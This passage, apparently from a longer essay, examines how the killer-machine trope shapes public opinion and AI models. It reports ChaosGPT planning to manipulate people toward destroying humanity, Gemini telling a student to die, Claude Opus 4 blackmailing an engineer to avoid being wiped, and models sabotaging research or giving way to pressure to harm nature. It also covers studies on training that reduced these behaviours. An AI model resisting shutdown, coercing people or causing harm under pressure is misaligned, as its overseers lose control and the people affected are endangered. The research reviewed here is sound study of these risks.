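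The students seldom treated the plots as predictions. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it greatly exaggerated a real problem, and they tended to place its disasters 100 or 200 years away. This is roughly what Yudkowsky noticed in 2007, when people who didn't believe in Skynet still used it as the starting point for their thinking. But the students were more critical of science fiction than his complaint suggests. Some observed that films need conflict to attract an audience, and a few had become more favorable to AI because they found the films so one-sided.

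Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between the two kinds of future an "imagination gap" and blame it largely on the lack of hopeful stories. The gap is clear in the interviews, but its cause is less certain. Every student had grown up with these films, so there was no comparison group. Disasters may just be easier to describe than improvements, because a disaster has a beginning and victims, while a society in which things go well has no obvious plot. Comparing AI with a technology that few famous films depict would help separate the two explanations.

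Vicsek and Pinter also worry that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. The trope could mislead even people who don't believe the films in this way. If a researcher warns about machines that resist being switched off, listeners may think of Skynet and assume the danger is a century or two away. The interviews make this plausible, but Vicsek and Pinter didn't test it, for example by presenting the same warning with and without a resemblance to a film.

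By 2024–25, the students relied less on science fiction and more on their own experience of ChatGPT and similar tools. They talked more about misinformation, unfair decisions and lost jobs. Some thought the technology made the films look exaggerated, while others thought it made them look more plausible. The American surveys of 2020 predate this change, so they are best read as a record of opinion when few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation. The interviews are more recent but can't show how common any view is, because 60 students in one city don't represent Hungary or anywhere else.

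### How podcast guests argue about the danger

People also hear about AI from experts, whose reasons can be compared with those in the films. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed what guests said about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview show popular with technology researchers, in 493 episodes from 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

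Speakers reached 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones about whether AI could destroy humanity. When their arguments were grouped by shared causes, four chains of reasoning from four speakers involved a hostile uprising. In 14 chains from 12 speakers, an AI pursued goals that left no place for people, which is the argument from indifference. Other speakers thought that technology was growing faster than people's ability to control it (11 chains), or that AI would make humans obsolete (7 chains).

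In the uprising argument, as Koçak and colleagues summarize it, machines become capable or escape control, then turn hostile, "following the Skynet/Terminator or Frankenstein pattern", and destroy their makers. The summary names these stories but gives no motive for the hostility, such as people having ruined the planet or mistreated the machines. The students in Budapest did much the same when they answered with a title.

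One of the optimistic arguments shares VIKI's premise that humanity is a danger to itself. In six chains of argument, five speakers say that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change threaten humanity, that much of this danger is of its own making, and that an advanced AI could deal with these threats. They conclude that AI is more likely to save people from destroying themselves than to destroy them. VIKI would agree with nearly all of this, but she has a different idea of what saving people involves. The optimistic argument, at least in summary, doesn't explain how the AI would stop people who didn't want to be stopped.

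Koçak and colleagues also traced disputes between pessimists and optimists to their roots, meaning disagreements that settling another one wouldn't resolve. About 40% of the roots concerned causes and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 11% concerned values, although value claims made up about 17% of the premises. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will develop slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. Neither argues about whether humanity deserves to survive, the question that matters most to the trope's machines.

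These are the views of invited guests, many of them experts, so they don't show what the podcast's listeners believe. Counting chains measures how often speakers used an argument, not how good it is. But the counts suggest that the hostile machine is a fairly small part of expert discussion, and that these guests talked about badly chosen goals several times as often.

### Testing the verdict itself

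A few surveys ask what people fear AI might do, which comes a little closer to asking about its motive. In May 2023, Ipsos interviewed a representative sample of 1,008 Poles for a report on AI in popular culture by students at SWPS University. Of these, 48% feared AI in human form, 47% feared that it would become independent of people, and 45% feared close bonds between people and AI. The fears about human form and close bonds fit Jocasta or the later Ultron better than Agent Smith. Every machine rebellion requires independence, but someone can fear an independent machine without assuming any particular motive. Neither the state of the planet nor human wickedness is among the main fears the university reports.

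None of these studies isolates the idea that a machine would condemn people for what they have done to nature. *The Matrix* appears in several of them, but as a title or an image of captivity, and nobody asked viewers what they made of Smith's speech comparing humans to a virus. A person could remember the film's pods and green code without remembering that speech.

An experiment could test how the machine's verdict on humanity affects viewers by changing only its reason for attacking. Researchers would randomly assign viewers to one of three short films. In two of them, the same machine, with the same voice, attacks the same city. In one version it explains that humanity is destroying the living world, and in the other it wants the land for its factories and expresses no opinion about people. The third film would be of similar length and have no AI in it.

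Afterward, everyone would answer an open question, such as "If an AI ever harmed a great many people, why do you think it would do so?" This question would have to come before any list of possible motives, because a list can suggest ideas, which may explain the difference between the two British polls. People who didn't know which film each participant had watched would then sort the answers. A later question would ask how best to reduce the danger, with choices such as treating the planet better or changing how companies design AI. If the film with the verdict moved people toward the first choice, it would have led them to apply Klaatu's lesson to AI.

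The researchers should ask again some weeks later, since the effect might fade or grow. Jones and Paris cite a 2007 paper by the psychologists Markus Appel and Tobias Richter titled "Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time." One possible reason for such an increase is that people remember an idea after forgetting that it came from a story.

The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose that 5% of people who saw the factory version would mention human wickedness or the planet, and 10% of those who saw the verdict. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

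(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430 people

If 38% of participants did not return for the later questions, as in Brewer and colleagues' survey, each of the three groups would need to start with about 700 people, or 2,100 in all. That is only slightly more than they interviewed in 2020. A fourth group could hear the same speech about nature from a human villain, which would also allow a comparison between machine and human judges.

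Such an experiment would measure the effect of one more story on people who already know many. Nearly all the participants would know of Skynet, and some would know Smith's speech by heart. A small result could therefore mean that the verdict doesn't persuade people, or that earlier stories had already persuaded them. Asking the open question before the film as well as after would show how many people already thought that a machine might attack humanity for its sins.

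## Language models that repeat the trope, 2023 to 2026

Language models learn from a large amount of science fiction, and a few have produced something like Agent Smith's speech. In the best-known cases, either a person asked for it or nobody has explained why the model produced it. Researchers have also tested the broader worry that training on text about badly behaved AIs teaches models to behave badly.

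### ChaosGPT and the Gemini message

In April 2023 someone told ChaosGPT, a modified version of Auto-GPT, to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. Auto-GPT is free software in which a language model (here OpenAI's GPT-3.5) breaks a goal into steps and carries them out by itself. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user also assigned ChaosGPT the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI".

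The program searched Google for the most destructive weapon ever built and found the Tsar Bomba, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then generated a plan to gain the power it would need to get such a weapon by manipulating people on Twitter. The plan was to win people over with an emotional appeal, claiming that humanity is so selfish and destructive "that we must destroy it to save the planet". Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* quotes the resulting post: "we must eliminate them before they cause more harm to our planet."

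ChaosGPT made the same charge as Smith and proposed the same remedy, but it started with an order to destroy humanity and then looked for an argument that would attract followers. Its goals did not include saving the planet. It also recruited a second AI agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace, and ChaosGPT failed to persuade it otherwise. Both agents ran on GPT-3.5, so the same language model produced opposite positions under different instructions.

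When Vice reported the story, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two posts to an account with 19 followers. Still, the episode suggests that language models readily produce the accusation that humans are harming the planet. GPT-3.5 gave it as a reason for killing everyone that people might accept. But this was a single run of a program whose user had chosen its character.

The second incident involved no such instructions, as far as anyone has reported. In November 2024 a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework on the problems of aging adults. Gemini addressed him as "human", called him "a burden on society", "a drain on the earth" and "a blight on the landscape", and asked him to die. His sister, who was sitting next to him, told CBS News that the message could have pushed someone who was alone and already struggling "over the edge" (*Google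 AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*).

Google replied that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one broke its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. This explains little, because the message was cruel but made sense, and Google didn't identify anything in the conversation or the training that produced it. The homework may have supplied some of the vocabulary, since people talk about old age as a burden on society, but that is a guess.

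The message was addressed to "You and only you", so it condemned one person and not the species, although "a drain on the earth" sounds like Smith. It also contained no evidence against the student.

A model with its own opinion of humanity would form it without being asked, from information that didn't already assume it, and would express it again when researchers reworded the question. ChaosGPT doesn't meet the first condition. Gemini's message may meet it, but one message can't show a settled opinion.

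### Manifestos on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in early 2026, seemed to offer better evidence. Futurism reported that one post there, "AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", called humans a "plague" that "do not need to exist". Agent Smith uses the word "plague" in The Matrix, and the network's agents were supposed to be posting by themselves.

But a human could have written it. A researcher at the security company Wiz found that anyone with some technical skill could pose as any agent on the site, according to Fortune (2026).

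*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), an analysis of nearly 227,000 posts, tries to distinguish agents acting alone from agents prompted by a person. The agents' software checks Moltbook at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person is involved. Each account's score is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores about 0.25. Scores below 0.5 suggest an agent acting alone, and scores above 1 suggest a person is prompting it. The account behind the first anti-human manifesto scored 0.88, which is between the two thresholds and so doesn't indicate whether a person prompted it.

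A 44-hour shutdown of the site provided clearer evidence. Afterward people had to reconnect their agents, and the ones that ran automatically came back first. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06%, which suggests that people had been keeping them going. Some of the drop may just be a fad passing, since other popular themes also became rarer. But those themes fell by factors of about 1.5 to 4, and anti-human posts fell by a factor of seven, the most of any theme. A language model may still have written many of them at a person's request, as happened with ChaosGPT.

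### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Even if people asked for all of these speeches, the models had to learn them somewhere. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. To predict the next line of a story in which engineers are about to switch off a computer, it has to learn what computers in such stories do. In post-training, developers train the model further to play a helpful assistant. The assistant is also an AI, so what the model has learned about AIs in general may carry over to that role.

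Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AIs behaving badly. It goes further than the claim that films like *The Terminator* frighten people, because it implies that a model trained on text about Skynet might come to act like Skynet.

Besides films and novels, that text includes news, forum arguments and research papers about how AI could go wrong. If the hypothesis is right, Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's warnings about indifferent machines could do some of the same harm as the stories they criticize.

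*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, is concerned that the problem may become far worse once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs. People have written worse things about superhuman AIs than about ordinary chatbots.

### Changing what a model learns about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of the hypothesis. It compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, and the models differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI.

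The researchers trained four models. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs doing the wrong thing in high-stakes situations, while the other's showed AIs doing the right thing and explained why.

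The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
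| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The difference between 45% and 51% is less alarming than it may look, because a model that answered at random would score 50%. Adding documents about misaligned AIs made no difference on the questions they didn't cover. The second row has stronger evidence for the hypothesis. Removing text about AI cut misaligned answers by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, which suggests that what people have already written about AI does some harm.

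The documents about aligned AIs had by far the largest effect. The effect extended to questions the documents didn't cover, so the model hadn't merely memorized answers. But those questions also came from writing about AI safety and dealt with similar dangers, such as deception and power-seeking.

Post-training reduced these differences but did not eliminate them. All four models received the same post-training, and the researchers then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included documents about aligned AIs. The gap between the two fell from 36 points to 25.

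After post-training, the model that had seen extra documents about misaligned AIs behaved better than the one that had seen only ordinary text, which doesn't fit the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behavior may be easier to train away if a model has already learned to recognize it. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, they found lasting harm.

The study provides little evidence about fiction in particular. The added documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news articles and lectures. The filter removed text about villains such as HAL along with ordinary discussion of AI, so the results can't show which kind of text caused the harm.

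Tice and colleagues tried to improve a model using only stories. They had out-of-copyright novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. The rewritten novels worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. Most of a novel is about other characters and events, and a small model may not be able to apply an example of loyalty to a question about sabotage. If so, films about bad machines may also teach a model less than their critics fear. But Smith's speech is directly about what machines should do to people, so it may teach a model more than Huck's companion does.

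The models were also too small to work through a long task or use software tools. The researchers could have them choose between two described actions, but couldn't observe what they would do with real work and access to someone's email.

### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic had run tests closer to that in 2025. In one fictional scenario, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to *Teaching Claude why*, a short public account of Anthropic's later research. Models from other companies also did so.

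The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), includes an example of the reasoning that led to blackmail. The model writes that its goal is to serve American interests and that it couldn't do so if it were decommissioned, so it should use the affair. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal here, as Bostrom predicted. The model doesn't accuse humanity, or even Kyle, of anything that would justify wiping them out.

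Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame a gap in Claude's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. When the test put Claude in charge of an email account, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They hypothesize that it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. This is plausible for this test, because a story that mentions an affair at the start usually makes it part of the plot.

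In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This is some evidence that safety training taught the model how Claude behaves, and less about how AIs behave in general. But the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, and the result doesn't show where the model's idea of other AIs came from.

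The researchers then tried to change that idea. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to think and act, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. After this training, blackmail fell from 65% of trials to 19%.

A simple formula shows what this result can and can't establish. Suppose the model treats the test as a story with probability s. It blackmails Kyle with probability a if it does, and with probability b if it treats the test as real work. The overall rate is then

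sa + (1 − s)b

Suppose a model treats a situation as fiction with probability s, and misbehaves at rate a when it does and at rate b when it treats the situation as real. Its overall rate of misbehavior is then sa + (1 − s)b. With invented values of 0.7 for s, 0.9 for a and 0.05 for b, that rate is about 65%. If the new documents taught the model that AIs in stories behave well, a might fall to 0.25, and the overall rate would be 19%. But the overall rate would also be about 19% if a stayed at 0.9 and s fell to about 0.16 because the model had learned to treat such situations as real. The measured drop fits both explanations, even though in the second the model's idea of what AIs do in stories hasn't improved.

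Training without stories also reduced misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Training on a fairly small set of these cut the average rate of misbehavior across a blackmail test and two others from 22% to around 1%. Examples in which an AI declined to misbehave cut it only to 15%, while examples in which the AI also explained its values cut it to about 3%, so the explanations seem to have mattered more than the actions.

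### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

Many news reports simplified this research. Anthropic had written on X that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web (2026) made the strongest claim, writing that "Claude did what the stories said it would do." Leistner (2026) reported Anthropic's statement for Euronews under the headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, and Ars Technica (2026) used the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*.

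Anthropic encouraged this reading, but its evidence doesn't establish it. "Internet text" covers much more than fiction. In the technical account, Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they don't test this. Their experiments show that good stories can improve a model, which doesn't establish that it learned bad behavior from stories.

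The headlines also leave out the gap in training, which was the part of the explanation that Anthropic was responsible for. Old stories could have supplied the behavior and training could have failed to replace it, but a company can fix only the training. Anthropic changed its training, and by its account every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to the May 2026 post scored perfectly on the blackmail test, though those models had presumably learned from much the same science fiction as Claude Opus 4.

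A perfect score doesn't prove that a model is safe, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios much like the test, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in less familiar situations.

To test the headline, researchers could pretrain two copies of a capable model, one without fiction about AI in its training data and the other without nonfiction about AI, and give both the blackmail test. If the first copy blackmailed Kyle much less often than the second, the stories would be the main cause. This would be expensive because the models would have to be large enough to handle email and pursue a goal over many steps.

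### Comparing fictional machines with a real model

Language models may learn from fictional machines, but their answers don't necessarily endorse what those machines do. *SciFi-Benchmark*, a paper by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, used a language model to recall important decisions that machines make in 824 books, films and other works, turn each decision into a question, and add alternative answers. Three people judged the answers to 51 questions from six works, including *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

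The fictional machines' decisions matched the human judgments only 21.2% of the time. When asked which answers were desirable, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 79.4% of the time. Giving it written rules raised agreement to as much as 95.8%. The highest score came with a slightly amended version of Asimov's Three Laws, which VIKI used against people. When the researchers told the model to swap good and bad, its score under the amended laws fell to 45%. With a list of 128 rules derived from science fiction, it still scored 92.3% under the same instruction.

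Gemini's scores make it look better in this comparison than it should. The model only had to recognize a bad decision, not resist making one. The scores also cover only the answers all three people agreed on, which are probably the easier ones. The researchers see the results as a challenge to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis because Gemini understood that nobody wants the whole planet turned into paperclips, but the thesis is about a machine's goals, not its understanding.

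One question comes close to the trope because the language model got *The Terminator* wrong. In its version, Skynet is about to launch its missiles out of an "imperative to preserve life on this planet," whereas the original Skynet attacks in self-defense. The model apparently gave Skynet Smith's or Klaatu's motive because that motive has become so closely associated with killer machines.

Everyone rejected the launch, including Gemini when it had a set of rules. They preferred answers in which the machine explains its concerns, looks for other solutions or asks human experts to check its conclusion. These are all objections to the third step of the machines' argument, that nothing milder will work. But in the question, the machine has already identified people as the greatest threat, so the question tests only whether a model would act on that judgment, not whether it would reach it.

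The researchers also had a language model label the reasons for bad decisions in 783 works. The most common were misinterpreting instructions and weighing some people's interests against others', at about 15% each. Self-preservation accounted for 5%. None of the ten most common labels refers to nature or contempt for people, but the labels may be unreliable because the model described Skynet incorrectly.

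### The search for an ecological verdict

The studies by Tice, Kutasov and their colleagues concern AI misbehavior in general, such as deception, sabotage and resisting shutdown. Neither isolates the idea that humanity deserves to be removed for what it has done to nature, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Two studies from 2026 do examine how models handle environmental topics.

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 models questions from a long-running German survey of environmental attitudes. Nineteen scored higher than the average German on both concern about the environment and beliefs about it, which is far from wanting people gone. Most of the models answered that emitting a ton of carbon dioxide should cost between 50 and 200 euros, while Germany's environment agency estimates the damage at 300. Their answers also changed when the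 researchers assigned them a role, such as chief financial officer, or told them that the user had that job, which would make them unreliable judges of humanity.

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, tested what models choose when protecting nature conflicts with a target. Each scenario offers one option that benefits everyone and another that does irreversible harm for a short-term gain. Without pressure, the open model Qwen3-30B never chose the harmful option in 22 scenarios. Under the strongest pressure, which included instructions to ignore side effects, it did so in 17. Most of the 21 widely used models in a related test also expressed high concern and then gave way under pressure. So far, these models' usual failing is to sacrifice nature when told to, which is nearly the opposite of Smith's failing.

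Northen and Wang also trained versions of Qwen to value the welfare of people, the biosphere and AI together. The most lightly trained version chose the harmful option only once in the 22 scenarios under the strongest pressure. Including people avoids the danger of a machine that values only the biosphere, but it is more debatable whether to include the AI's own continued capability, since a model that values this may have a reason to resist shutdown.

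Northen and Wang deliberately kept misanthropy out of one set of 13 scenarios, where no option sacrifices people "for nature". Another 64 scenarios separate the three interests, so an option can help one while harming another. Some of these may require the same choice that Smith and Klaatu make. Northen and Wang report how often two of their trained models chose a harmful option in this set, but they leave the question of which interests the models sacrificed, and for which others, to later work.
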